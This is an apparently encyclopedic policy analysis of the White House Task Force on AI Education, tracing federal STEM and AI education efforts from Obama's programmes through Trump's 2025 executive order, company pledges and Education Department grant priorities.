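# The White House Task Force on AI Education in Trump Administration AI Policy

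## Federal computing and STEM education programmes, 2009 to 2023

The White House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Education is a group of US cabinet secretaries and White House officials that President Donald Trump created by executive order on April 23, 2025. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), chairs it. In the White House's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (2025), Trump directed the task force to promote AI literacy, coordinate federal work on AI education and plan a national AI contest for students and educators.

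Earlier presidents had tried similar programmes, mostly presented as computer science or STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) education. They faced the same legal and financial limits as the Task Force does now.

### What Washington can do about schools

States and local districts run American public schools and provide most of their funding. Moore and Nelson (2026), in *Revenues and Expenditures for Public Elementary and Secondary Education*, put public schools' total revenue at $1.04 trillion in the 2023–24 school year. The federal government supplied $121.2 billion of that, or 11.7 percent. This share was unusually high because about a third of the federal money was pandemic aid. Without that aid, it would have been about 8 percent. The federal share has generally stayed below 10 percent since 2002, except during national crises, according to the Congressional Research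 Service's *Funding for Public Elementary and Secondary Schools* (2026).

Under the U.S. Code, federal education programmes also give no official the power to exercise "direction, supervision, or control over the curriculum" of a school, or over its choice of textbooks. Only Congress can change this rule. Trump endorsed it in April 2017, when he ordered the Education Department to search its regulations for breaches of it. A president therefore cannot require schools to teach computing or AI, and has to encourage them through money, advice, publicity and prizes.

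The money comes mainly through formula grants and discretionary grants, as defined in the U.S. Department of Education's *Grants and Programs*. A formula grant goes automatically to states or local governments under a rule that Congress has written into law, based on figures such as population or poverty. A discretionary grant goes to the winners of a competition, which an administration can partly shape. The department can announce a "priority", a subject that applicants must address or that gives them an advantage if they do. In *K-12 Education* (2024), the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, counted 15 announcements of department-wide priorities between 2001 and 2021. STEM and computer science was among the three most common themes in the largest school grant programmes it examined. The department awarded about $6 billion in discretionary grants in fiscal year 2023, so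 priorities give an administration real influence, though over a small part of school spending. They are also easy to undo. The second Trump administration replaced the Biden administration's 2021 priorities with a single notice, the U.S. Department of Education's *Final Priorities and Definitions*.

An executive order has the force of law, but it cannot draw more money than Congress has appropriated, and any later president can revoke it. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a rule on telling contractors' employees about their union rights. George H. W. Bush introduced it in 1992, Bill Clinton reversed it in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001 and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009. A presidential memorandum, which Trump used for computer science in 2017, has the same limits.

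### Obama's two campaigns

Obama launched Educate to Innovate in November 2009 to interest more students in STEM subjects and careers. It needed no statute because companies and foundations paid for almost all of it, according to the Mathematical Association of America's notice *White House Launches New Campaign to Foster Interest in Math and Science*. Cavanagh (2009), in *Obama Backing 'STEM' Education*, reported opening commitments of $260 million. Time Warner Cable committed $100 million of this over five years to a campaign to connect students with after-school activities.

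These totals mix cash with in-kind support (goods and services whose dollar value is an estimate). In March 2015, the White House said in *President Obama Announces Over $240 Million in New STEM Commitments* (2015) that the campaign had passed $1 billion in "financial and in-kind support". Ten months later it described the same achievement as more than $1 billion of "private-sector investment", which sounds more like cash.

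Obama's wider push on STEM also produced 100Kin10, a network of organisations that set out to add 100,000 STEM teachers in ten years. An evaluation that 100Kin10 published counted more than 100,000 by 2021. This is a firmer result than a sum of pledges, but it doesn't measure what pupils learned, and some of the teachers would presumably have entered the profession anyway.

In January 2016, Obama announced Computer Science for All, which aimed to give every student the chance to learn computer science. By some estimates, only a quarter of schools then offered computer science with programming. Obama asked Congress for $4 billion over three years for states and $100 million in competitive grants for school districts, according to the White House's *President Obama Announces Computer Science For All Initiative* (2016). Each state would write a five-year plan, and every state with a well-designed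 plan would get money to train teachers, buy materials and expand courses.

Congress never approved the $4 billion that Obama had requested (Wolfe, 2017, *Trump Orders Education Department to Prioritize STEM & Computer Science Activities*). The part of the plan that went ahead drew on existing funds and needed no vote. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research and much of federal STEM education, committed $120 million over five years. The Corporation for National and Community Service, the agency behind AmeriCorps, committed up to $17 million over three years for teacher training. Together, these commitments came to about one-thirtieth of Obama's request.

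The NSF thought its share could prepare as many as 9,000 more high-school teachers. Companies also pledged over $60 million in philanthropy, and the nonprofit Code.org planned to train 25,000 teachers within the year. Wolfe credited the initiative with more action by states and districts. That is plausible, but the initiative's effect is hard to isolate because 17 states, by the White House's count, had begun to accept computer science towards graduation in the three years before Obama announced it.

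### The 2017 memorandum: following $200 million a year

On September 25, 2017, Trump signed a memorandum to his education secretary, Betsy DeVos, published in the Federal Register as *Increasing Access to High-Quality Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics (STEM) Education* (2017). He said he wanted to give young people the skills for secure, well-paid jobs, and noted that 60 percent of high schools offered no computer programming. He told DeVos to make STEM, and computer science in particular, a priority in awarding grants, and to set "a goal of devoting at least $200 million in grant funds per year" to these subjects.

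The memorandum contained no request for new money. Each year, within 30 days of Congress passing the final budget, DeVos had to name the grant programmes that would count and estimate the total. After the year ended, she had to report to the White House Office of Management and Budget on how the department had spent the money and whether access had grown.

Wolfe pointed out, however, that Trump's budget request for fiscal year 2018 would have eliminated three programmes, worth about $3.7 billion together, whose funds states and districts could use for STEM, among other purposes. Wolfe (2018) reported in *FY19 Appropriations Bills* that appropriators in both chambers again declined to eliminate them in their bills for fiscal year 2019.

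The day after the memorandum was signed, technology executives pledged more than $300 million over five years for computer science in schools. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Salesforce each promised $50 million. All four had worked with the Obama administration on Computer Science for All, so some of this money may have funded work already under way.

The first grants under the new priority came in 2018. In April the department opened two competitions that favoured STEM and computer science, according to Spaces4Learning's *U.S. Department of Education Announces STEM, Computer Science Education Grant Opportunities* (2018). The $75 million Supporting Effective Educator Development programme pays for teacher training, and the $120 million Education Innovation and Research (EIR) programme tests new teaching ideas and expands the ones that work.

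Klein (2018), in *Betsy DeVos Steers Federal Grant for 'Innovation' to STEM Programs*, reported that Congress had told the department to spend at least $50 million of EIR on STEM but had refused the administration's wish to devote the whole programme to it. When the department named 18 winners that October, Klein found a STEM element in at least 11, including $3.9 million for a personalised computer science programme in New York and $7.8 million to help elementary teachers in a Texas charter network teach STEM. The STEM Education Coalition's *Coalition Applauds STEM Focus in FY 2018 EIR Awards* put the number at 10 and described the previous year's awards as only minimally about STEM. The STEM priority and the instruction from Congress together changed which applicants won.

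In November 2018 DeVos announced that the department had beaten the target with $279 million. The department's press release, published by the Southern Maryland Chronicle as *Department will continue to focus on plugging "leaks" in the STEM education* (2018), broke the sum down by programme.

| Programme | Main purpose | Counted as STEM, fiscal year 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| GEAR UP (two competitions) | Preparing low-income pupils for college | $128.4 million |
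| Education Innovation and Research | Testing and expanding teaching ideas | $66.8 million |
| Supporting Effective Educator Development | Teacher training | $28.2 million |
| Innovative Approaches to Literacy | Reading | $26.7 million |
| Teacher Quality Partnership | Teacher preparation | $16.4 million |
| Four smaller items | Various | about $12.5 million |

None of this money came from a new appropriation produced by Trump's memorandum. The closest to one was the $50 million for STEM within EIR, which Congress set aside inside an existing programme. The set-aside grew to $60 million in fiscal year 2019 and $65 million in 2020. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the administration had asked for $100 million for 2020.

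About $111 million, or 40 percent of the total, went through EIR and the two teacher programmes. The case for redirection is strongest here because a STEM priority in those competitions could change which applicants won awards, and there is evidence that it did so in EIR.

More than half of the total, about $155 million, came from GEAR UP and the literacy programme, neither of which is meant to teach science or computing. The department said it had applied its STEM priority to these programmes too, and some grant winners probably added STEM activities to their plans. But it gave no figure for those activities, and much of this money seems to have been relabelled as STEM funding. Without GEAR UP, the total would have been about $151 million and DeVos would have missed the goal.

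Federal counts of STEM education funding remained generous. For fiscal year 2020, the U.S. Department of Education's *YOU Belong in STEM* lists grants that "can support STEM". These include $185 million for EIR, nearly three times what Congress had reserved for STEM within that programme. The list also includes $151.2 million for the TRIO college-access programmes and $300,000 for Braille training.

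In fiscal year 2019, STEM projects won $78 million of EIR's $123 million, and over 85 percent of those projects focused specifically on computer science, according to THE Journal's *ED Awards $78M in STEM Grants* (2019). In December 2023, under President Joe Biden, STEM received $90.3 million of $277 million, Education Week (2023) reported. STEM funding had grown, but its share of the total had fallen from 63 percent to 33 percent.

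It is harder to say what pupils gained from the $200 million. EIR pays for evaluations of individual projects. One of these, SRI's *Mathematics, 3D Printing, and Computational Thinking Through Work-Based Learning*, found that only 65 percent of participating teachers used all three of a project's modules with all their classes in its first year, which the pandemic disrupted. The only check Trump ordered on the $200 million as a whole was DeVos's yearly report to the budget office. The sum also amounts to only about $4 for each of the roughly 49 million pupils in public schools, compared with total school revenue of $21,065 per pupil in 2023–24.

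### From STEM to AI, 2018 to 2023

Trump's next initiative covered adult workers as well as students, and relied on employers. In July 2018 he signed an executive order creating a National Council for the American Worker, and companies began to sign the Pledge to America's Workers, a promise to provide training, apprenticeships and other opportunities over five years. The pledge included no federal funding. Companies promised about 3.8 million opportunities at the launch and more than 16 million by 2020. These figures count promises, so they do not measure how many workers gained training they would otherwise have missed. The 2025 Pledge to America's Youth used the same method for AI education.

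Wolfe noticed another gap in the 2017 memorandum at the time. It applied only to the Education Department, while the NSF funded the largest share of federal STEM education programmes. The five-year STEM strategy of December 2018 set common aims for the agencies but appropriated no money. An interagency committee wrote it under a 2010 law that required such plans. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Is Working to Ensure All Americans Have Access* lists the strategy's goals as basic STEM literacy, more diversity in STEM careers and a workforce ready for STEM jobs. The strategy pursued these goals partly through partnerships and the teaching of "computational thinking", roughly the habit of breaking a problem into steps that a computer could carry out.

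AI became a separate subject of federal computing and STEM education policy in February 2019, when Trump issued Executive Order 13859, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Most of the order concerned research, data and technical standards. In its workforce section, Trump told agencies that give educational grants to consider AI a priority within existing fellowship and service programmes. He also asked the government's AI committee to advise the STEM education committee. Again, the order provided no new money, and it emphasised training specialists more than teaching every child about AI. Trump repeated the fellowship instruction almost word for word in the April 2025 order.

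Congress gave AI education a firmer basis with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which stays in force when presidents change. The Act was part of the annual defence bill, which became law on January 1, 2021, over Trump's veto. One of the Act's purposes is to prepare the present and future workforce for AI, and it lists support for school, college and vocational education among the initiative's activities. It authorised about $4.8 billion for the NSF over five years, for AI research and education together. Congress has to appropriate authorised money separately, so the figure is a poor guide to what schools received. The April 2025 order takes its legal definition of AI from the Act.

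The Education Department published *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Teaching and Learning* in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. Its Office of Educational Technology wrote mainly about AI as a tool for teachers and pupils, such as software that adapts exercises or drafts lesson plans, and less about teaching children how AI works. The office's first recommendation was to keep "humans in the loop", so that teachers would make the important decisions about their pupils. It also called for guidelines specific to education and more research on safety and trust. The report was advisory and had no grant programme attached.

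## From Biden's AI order to the Task Force, October 2023 to April 2025

On October 30, 2023, five months after that report came out, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set AI policy for the whole federal government on subjects from biological weapons to mortgage lending. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is 36 pages long, and one paragraph deals directly with schools. In it, Biden gave the secretary of education 365 days to develop guidance on "safe, responsible, and nondiscriminatory uses of AI in education". The guidance had to include an "AI toolkit" for education leaders that would turn the May 2023 report into practical advice on human review of AI decisions, privacy and guardrails.

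The order's instructions on workers were longer, and covered both training and protection. The secretary of labor had 180 days to report on how federal programmes could help people who lost their jobs to AI, and to publish best practices for employers on matters such as job losses, pay, safety and the monitoring of staff. Biden told the NSF to "prioritize available resources" for AI education and workforce development, through programmes it already ran. The Energy Department was to start a pilot programme that aimed to train 500 new researchers by 2025, but Biden did not set a goal of teaching every child about AI.

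### The toolkit and EducateAI

The U.S. Department of Education released its toolkit, *Empowering Education Leaders* (2024), in October 2024, days before the deadline. Its ten modules cover topics including privacy and data security, and civil rights, accessibility and digital equity, according to THE Journal's *ED Releases Toolkit for Intentional Use of AI in Education* (2024). The toolkit describes its guidance as "non-regulatory", so schools were free to ignore it.

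The department also published a guide for software developers and guidance from its civil rights office on avoiding discriminatory uses of AI. Both appear in the State of Connecticut's *2025 US Department of Education Publication Archive* (2025). The civil rights guidance was useful to school districts when buying products. Anil Hurkadli, a former acting deputy director of the department's Office of Educational Technology, told K-12 Dive that districts without a clear understanding of civil rights law risk buying products that conflict with it.

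The NSF's main contribution for schools was EducateAI. In *Advancing education for the future AI workforce (EducateAI)*, two NSF assistant directors invited proposals for AI teaching materials and teacher training, from preschool to college. They didn't cite Biden's AI order, but they copied one of its sentences, on "responsible innovation, competition, and collaboration", almost word for word. They said EducateAI was not "a new competition or a new program", and most applicants had to go through two existing programmes, one of which shares its name with Obama's Computer Science for All. In September 2024 the NSF put an estimated $8 million into five EducateAI projects (ExecutiveGov, *NSF Allocates Funds for EducateAI to Help Develop Future AI Workforce*), a twenty-fifth of DeVos's earlier annual target for STEM grants.

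The toolkit and EducateAI fared differently after January 2025. On March 12, the Education Department told all seven employees of the Office of Educational Technology that it was abolishing the office. The office's publications, including its AI guidance, then disappeared from the web, according to K-12 Dive. Outside groups saved copies, including New America in *An Archive of Former Office of Education Technology (OET) Resources* (2025). The toolkit therefore seems to have gone offline because the office closed, not because Trump had revoked the order that led to it.

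The NSF has marked the EducateAI letter as archived, but the agency continued the work under another name. In *Expanding K-12 Resources For AI Education*, it later invited its existing grant holders to apply for extra money, presenting the April 2025 order as a reason to build on earlier AI investments. James Moore, who had co-signed the EducateAI letter, also spoke for the new funding, according to ASME's *NSF Launches New Funding Opportunities for AI STEM Education*. But Miller and Zimmer (2025) reported that five days before Trump signed the order, a Colorado professor learned that the NSF was ending her grant for research on AI literacy.

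### The two orders of January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 Biden orders and memoranda he revoked in Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), and he gave no reason specific to AI. He also told the directors of the White House's domestic and economic policy councils to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders, and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate.

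Three days later, on January 23, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which set a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He ordered a second review, this time only of actions taken under Biden's AI order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. He also gave his advisers 180 days, until July 22, 2025, to write an AI action plan. The order is easy to mistake for the revocation of Biden's because its opening section states that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", but the text in the Federal Register (2025) already refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110".

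Neither order deals with AI in education. The January 20 order mentions education only in the titles of other orders it revokes, such as one on reopening schools during the pandemic, and the January 23 order doesn't mention it.

The revocation of Biden's order had a limited effect on schools. It ended the instruction for the NSF to prioritize AI education, along with Biden's general principles on safety and civil rights. But the Education Department had finished its nonbinding toolkit three months earlier.

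### The April 2025 order, clause by clause

On April 23, 2025, Trump signed seven orders on education. The one on AI made it policy to promote "AI literacy and proficiency among Americans". Agencies would do this by bringing AI into education, training teachers and introducing children to AI early.

The Task Force consists of its chair, the secretaries of agriculture, labor, energy and education, the director of the NSF, and three White House officials. Those officials are the assistant to the president for domestic policy, the assistant to the president for policy, and the special advisor for AI and crypto, then David Sacks. The chair can add the heads of other agencies and offices. The membership list in the White House's *AI education* also includes the head of the First Lady's office. The Task Force has no seats for teachers, states or school districts.

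The Task Force must carry out the policy as well as coordinate federal work. Trump gave it no budget and did not require it to report to him or to Congress. The 2017 memorandum, by contrast, set a dollar target and required a yearly report to the budget office.

Most of the other instructions have deadlines. Counted from April 23, they fall as follows.

| Deadline | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| July 22, 2025 (90 days) | Task Force | Plan the Presidential Challenge; identify existing federal AI resources that could support work with states and districts |
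| July 22, 2025 (90 days) | Secretary of education | Issue guidance on using grants for AI; find ways for existing research programmes to help states and districts use AI |
| August 21, 2025 (120 days) | Secretary of education | Take steps to favour AI in teacher-training grants |
| August 21, 2025 (120 days) | NSF and secretary of agriculture | Take steps to favour research on AI in education |
| August 21, 2025 (120 days) | Secretary of labor | Expand AI apprenticeships, youth training and courses |
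| 12 months after the plan | Task Force agencies | Hold the Presidential Challenge |
| 180 days after the first partnerships | Task Force | Have teaching resources ready for K-12 classrooms |

The 90-day deadline fell on the same day as the one for the action plan.

The Presidential Challenge must have several age categories, separate geographic regions and a variety of themes. Its stated aims are to recognise students and educators, spread AI across the country and apply it to national problems. If the Task Force submitted its plan on the last permitted day, agencies would have until July 22, 2026 to hold the contest.

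Agencies must seek partnerships with AI companies, universities and nonprofits to develop online resources that teach K-12 students the basics of AI and critical thinking. This is probably the loosest part of the order, because it sets no deadline for forming a partnership, and the 180 days for getting resources ready begin only when the Task Force announces the first group of partners.

Trump's order requires the secretary of education to issue guidance on how schools can spend formula and discretionary grants on AI. Its examples are teaching materials, tutoring, and advice on colleges and careers. All three concern teaching with AI rather than teaching about it. The order covers both, often in the same clause.

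The secretary of education must favour AI in discretionary grants for teacher training under two existing laws. The money could go towards preparing computer science teachers to teach AI, helping all teachers work the basics of AI into their subjects, or using AI to cut paperwork or improve the training and evaluation of teachers. The NSF and the Agriculture Department must also create teacher training through their existing programmes. The Agriculture Department is involved because it supports 4-H, a national network of youth clubs, and the Cooperative Extension System, which brings university teaching to local communities.

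The longest part of the order gives the secretary of labor instructions on apprenticeships and job training. A registered apprenticeship combines paid work with training that meets government-approved standards. The secretary must set specific goals for increasing these apprenticeships in AI-related occupations and support national standards written by industry, which individual employers could adopt without registering their own. The secretary must also encourage states to use youth funds from the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main federal law on job training, to develop AI skills. The order also calls for grants to favor providers that offer AI courses to high-school students, if possible with college credit.

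None of this came with new money. The order names no sum, and it uses the word "existing" seven times, to describe funding vehicles, research programmes and discretionary funds, among other things. For K-12 teaching resources, Trump told the Task Force to use "industry commitments" and any federal funding it could identify. The order is also "subject to the availability of appropriations", but this is standard wording that appears in both of the January orders, so it is weak evidence on its own. An agency that favours AI within a fixed budget has less to spend on something else.

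### How the wording changed

Biden's AI order covered all of government, while Trump's April order covers only education, so comparing their word counts would be misleading. It is fairer to compare the April order mainly with what Biden wrote about schools and workers.

| Subject | Biden's AI order, October 2023 | April 2025 order |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Guidance on "safe, responsible" uses in schools | No mention; calls for "appropriate integration of AI into education" |
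| Discrimination | Guidance on "nondiscriminatory uses", with attention to underserved groups | No mention |
| Privacy | AI in schools should "align with privacy-related laws" | No mention |
| Competitiveness | Responsible innovation will let the United States "lead in AI" | AI skills will keep the country "a global leader in this technological revolution" |
| Jobs | Training, help for displaced workers, protection from surveillance and worse conditions | An "AI-ready workforce", apprenticeships and certificates |

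The two presidents were closest on competitiveness. Both wanted American leadership in AI, and Biden called for investment in education to secure it. They differed most clearly on jobs. Biden treated AI as both a source of jobs and a threat to them, and wanted workers to have a say through collective bargaining. In the April order, Trump treated AI as a set of skills that young people need to be employable, and included nothing for people whose jobs AI might replace.

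The missing safeguards matter more for the order's emphasis than for its legal effect, because federal privacy and civil rights laws still apply to schools and agencies have to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law". K-12 Dive reported that the Education Department later included ethics and compliance with privacy law among its principles for AI in schools. Still, the omission looks deliberate. In *Trump Executive Order Calls for Artificial Intelligence to Be Taught in Schools* (Koenig, 2025), Beth Rabbitt, who runs the education nonprofit The Learning Accelerator, pointed out that Trump had required measures against harm in a separate order on federal agencies' own use of AI.

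### A replacement or a continuation?

The April order only partly replaced what Trump had revoked in January. It restored a close equivalent of Biden's instruction to the NSF to favour AI education, but Trump did not bring back the guidance on safe and nondiscriminatory use or the help for displaced workers. The contest and the Task Force itself had no counterpart in Biden's AI order.

The closure of the Office of Educational Technology six weeks before the April order left a larger gap for schools, because the office had written the guidance that districts used. A group of cabinet secretaries can set priorities, but someone still has to write that guidance. Bernadette Adams, an AI specialist who lost her job at the office, said that much of the expertise needed to connect federal policy with schools "is now gone" (Langreo and Prothero, 2025, *Trump Wants Teachers Trained How to Use AI. Will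 It Work?*, Education Week).

More evidence points to continuity. Both presidents used the same legal definition of AI, and both relied on priorities within existing programmes. Biden had ordered the NSF to add at least four National AI Research Institutes to the 25 it was already funding, and Trump's April order named the institutes as a resource for schools. Langreo and Prothero described the April order's aims as "largely bipartisan". In *White House Executive Order on K-12 AI Education* (2025), Dave Touretzky of AI4K12, an initiative on teaching AI in schools, told colleagues that the order "reinforces the previous administration's designation of AI as a national priority" and that new funding would be available. The funding was new only in the sense that AI projects might win money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

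Competition had been a justification for this work before the April order. Trump's 2019 order rested on it, and NSF officials cited American leadership in the EducateAI letter. The April order dropped the other justifications. EducateAI was also meant to help groups "historically underrepresented in computing", and the word "inclusive" appears throughout the letter. The April order promises an opportunity for "every American" and mentions no group in particular. Adams criticized Democratic and Republican administrations alike for tending to treat AI as a workforce issue, and said the April order sidelined "teaching and learning, which is the heart of education".

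### First reactions

The administration argued that AI was spreading through every industry, and that teaching children about it early would better prepare them for work and keep the country ahead. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances AI Education for American Youth* (2025) gives the purpose as maintaining "America's global dominance in this technological revolution for future generations". Education Secretary Linda McMahon said classrooms "must better align their activities" with a changing workforce, according to Government Technology's *Trump Signs Executive Order to Ramp Up K-12 AI Education*.

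John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, connected a leaked draft of the order to China, which had just announced its own policy on AI in schools (Prothero and Langreo, 2025, *What Trump's Draft Executive Order on AI Could Mean for Schools*). The final order doesn't name China.

The White House offered no evidence that early lessons in AI lead to better jobs or more innovation. Its claim that teachers needed training had better support. In an Education Week survey from October 2024, 58 percent of teachers said they had received no professional development on using generative AI in the classroom.

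The sharpest criticism came from Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, a union with 1.8 million members. In a union statement, she called the order "a transparent attempt to open up schools to unaccountable tech companies" and said its safeguards for children were "wholly inadequate". The order's text supports her point about safeguards. She was wrong, however, to say that it "mandates that school districts spend their limited resources on unproven software", because the order doesn't require districts to buy anything.

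Others outside the union shared her worry about companies. Pam Amendola, an English teacher in Georgia, told Langreo and Prothero that she was "very excited" about the order but wary of how much influence education technology companies would have on the Task Force. She wanted it to rely on organisations that weren't mainly selling AI products.

School technology groups responded more warmly. The Consortium for School Networking (CoSN, 2025), which represents district technology leaders, welcomed the administration's focus and asked for district leaders and teachers to help shape the work. Six weeks earlier, it had been "alarmed" by the loss of the Office of Educational Technology's staff (CoSN, 2025). These positions are compatible, since the group wanted federal leadership on AI and had just lost the office that provided it. Julia Fallon, who heads the association of state educational technology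 directors, told Government Technology that she would watch how federal guidance dealt with bias, transparency and student privacy.

People who otherwise liked the order complained most often about money. Kris Hagel, chief information officer of a school district in Washington state, said that training was expensive and wished the administration had made "some sort of funding commitment". Alex Kotran, who runs the AI education nonprofit aiEDU, thought that even hundreds of millions of dollars would not be enough to change such a large and decentralised school system. He thought the order was valuable because the White House could, by setting an agenda, lead foundations and state agencies to contribute their own resources.

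Bailey thought that White House attention could also do harm. His example was Common Core, a set of shared state standards for English and mathematics, which he described as good work that became controversial once the federal government made it a priority.

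## The AI Action Plan, company pledges and job training, June to December 2025

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025, a day after the deadline Trump had set in January. The plan groups its proposals under three pillars. "Accelerate AI Innovation" covers cutting regulation, funding research and getting more organisations to use AI. "Build American AI Infrastructure" covers data centres, chip factories and the electricity to run them. "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security" covers selling American AI to allies and tightening export controls on chips.

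The pillars have 30 sections between them. Two are about workers, and none is about schools.

### Workers and schools in the plan

In AGORA's unofficial copy of the plan, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the section "Empower American Workers in the Age of AI" cites the April 2025 order and another April order on skilled trades as steps already taken. It then lists next steps for agencies. The Labor, Education and Commerce departments and the NSF should make AI skills a core objective of relevant education and training funds. The Treasury should clarify that employers can often pay for AI training tax-free.

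The AI Action Plan recommends that federal statistical agencies use data they already collect to study how AI affects jobs and wages. It also proposes an AI Workforce Research Hub in the Labor Department, which would publish regular analyses and plan for effects on jobs ranging from small to large.

Unlike the April order, the plan offers help to people whose jobs AI might replace. The Labor Department would use discretionary money, "where appropriate", to retrain them quickly. It would also explain how states could use Rapid Response funds, which normally help workers facing layoffs, to train people before they lose their jobs.

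The administration did not restore Biden's protections for people still in work. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Plan Ditches Worker Protections, Keeps Training Focus* (2025) cited attorneys who noted that the plan omits discrimination, pay and other legal issues raised by AI at work. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the worker proposals as mainly AI literacy and monitoring of the job market. That description gives too little weight to the retraining, though the plan specifies no funding amount for it.

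Schools come up mostly in the other section on workers, "Train a Skilled Workforce for AI Infrastructure", which covers the electricians, heating and cooling technicians and other skilled workers who build and maintain data centres. The Labor and Education departments and the NSF would introduce middle and high-school students to these jobs and expand pre-apprenticeships, which prepare people to enter an apprenticeship. The Education Department would advise states on updating vocational courses and letting more high-school students earn college credit.

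The plan's most specific proposals for schools are therefore about building data centres rather than understanding AI. Neither section on workers mentions the Task Force, teacher training or AI lessons for young children. The administration seems to have assumed that the April order already covered them.

### The Pledge to America's Youth

The April order had told the Task Force to rely partly on "industry commitments". In June 2025 the White House announced that more than 60 organisations had signed the Pledge to America's Youth. They promised to provide resources for young people and teachers over the next four years, through "funding and grants", teaching materials, technology, teacher training, workforce resources "and/or" expertise and mentoring. A signer can keep the promise by providing any one of these, and the Pledge sets no minimum contribution.

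Kratsios said at the Task Force's September 4 meeting that the pledge had more than 135 signers, according to Rev's transcript, *Task Force on A.I. Education*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company had recently committed $1 billion over three years to education and job training in the United States. Google announced that day that $150 million of this would go to grants for AI education and "digital well-being". It also offered its Gemini for Education software free to every American high school. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, promised to train two million American workers in AI skills over three years. The written version of his promise refers to "learners", including high-school students, rather than workers.

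The White House's *Major Organizations Commit to Supporting AI Education* collects the signers' own descriptions of their commitments, some of which are listed below.

| Signer | Commitment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Free Copilot, its AI assistant, for every K-12 student | One academic year |
| Amazon | AI training for 4 million learners; up to $30 million in credits for cloud and AI technology | By 2028 |
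| OpenAI | Certification of 10 million workers in the use of its tools | By 2030 |
| NVIDIA | Support for K-12 AI skills "valued at $25 million" | Five years |
| Pearson | Up to 250,000 vouchers for its own AI certificate, for high-school teachers | Not stated |
| xAI | $10 million for AI education for underserved young people | Not stated |
| Anthropic | $1 million for K-12 education in AI and cybersecurity | Three years |
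| Code.org | Free AI and computer science lessons for 9 million younger pupils a year | By 2028–29 |

The companies' pledges can't be added up, because they mix cash, credits, software and people reached. Some are also conditional or vague. Arist, a start-up that teaches by text message, promised to train five million people, and 20 million more if other signers gave it cloud and messaging credits. NVIDIA said it would "explore" grants and donations.

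Neither the Pledge nor the White House's announcement of it provides for checking whether signers deliver. The education company Learning.com, however, wrote that it had designed its programme to meet "metrics requested" by the Task Force, so officials may have asked some signers for figures. Kratsios said the public could see all the commitments on AI.gov, the administration's AI website. These commitments show what companies promised, as with the workers' pledge of 2018, but not what schools received.

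The commitments themselves give some support to the charge that vendors gain customers this way. Google, Microsoft and Adobe offered schools their own products. A school that builds its lessons around Copilot may have to start paying when the free year ends, or redo the lessons. HP used its entry to recommend its workstations to school districts. MagicSchool, which sells AI tools for teachers, promised to support the White House's "media and PR coverage" of AI literacy.

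Free software and courses still help districts that could not otherwise afford them, especially as the April order brought no new money. Some of these offers also protect schools against dependence on one company better than a free subscription does. Code.org promised open-source courses, and Anthropic promised a course for teachers under a Creative Commons licence, which lets schools reuse it without charge. Cameron Wilson of Code.org told the Task Force that learning to use AI "just won't be enough", and that students need to learn how it works.

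### Education Department grants

The Education Department took its main steps in the two days before the plan came out. On July 21, it proposed a new priority for discretionary grants. On July 22, the April order's deadline, McMahon told grantees in a letter that they could spend existing federal funds on AI.

According to the U.S. Department of Education, the letter covers the same three uses as the April order, including tutoring, provided that each complies with the law governing the grant. The letter's principles for responsible use, as listed by K-12 Dive, include leadership by educators and openness about how schools introduce new tools. The letter removed possible doubt about what schools could buy but required nothing of them. The department was still referring people to it in April 2026.

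The priority took nine months to finish and drew comments from more than 300 people and organisations. The final version, the U.S. Department of Education's *Final Priority and Definitions* (2026), took effect on May 13, 2026. McMahon can now attach it to any of the department's grant competitions as a requirement, as an advantage for applicants who meet it, or as an invitation that gives them no advantage. Its effect on spending depends on which she chooses for each competition.

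Applicants can meet the priority in any one of 22 ways. Half involve teaching people about AI, for example by expanding computer science courses or training teachers, and half involve using AI for tasks such as tutoring or reducing paperwork. A project could therefore qualify by giving pupils an AI tutor without teaching them how it works.

Many commenters wanted firmer safeguards. The department added the words "age-appropriate" and "ethical", and a new option for training teachers in methods suited to children's ages. But it left families and "those closest to the students" to decide what is age-appropriate. It also refused to set federal safety requirements, saying these were "optimally decided at the state and local level".

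John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute considered the priority mostly thoughtful. Bailey (2026), in *The US Department of Education Just Finalized Its AI in Education Priority*, stressed that it was "not a regulation, a mandate, or a new program". He noted that the department had rejected requests for parental consent rules, cybersecurity standards and disclosure of how vendors train their models, and he thought the department might later regret avoiding the question of consent.

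In January 2026 the U.S. Department of Education announced $169 million in awards to colleges from the Fund for the Improvement of Postsecondary Education, with AI as one of four themes. It set aside $50 million of this for AI, according to MeriTalk's *AI Takes Center Stage in New Federal Education Grants*. One example the department gave is a community college that will build AI into its nursing and information technology courses. The department used priorities written for this competition because its general AI priority was not yet final.

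Companies saw an opportunity in the federal grants. The technology reseller Carahsoft wrote in *Fund for the Improvement of Postsecondary Education (FIPSE) Special Projects Program* (2025) that grant winners "will rely on vendors" for platforms and services, so the worry about vendors applies to these grants as well as to the Pledge.

Part of the $50 million was for teaching future teachers the basics of AI and computer science, according to Granted AI's *AI Education Grants 2026*. The same guide says the NSF's extra grants for K-12 AI education give existing grant holders up to $300,000, or 20 percent of a project's original budget. This money expands established projects and does little for newcomers. When the Pledge was announced, Brian Stone, the NSF's acting head, likewise pointed to the agency's "ongoing efforts" to support teachers, not to a new programme.

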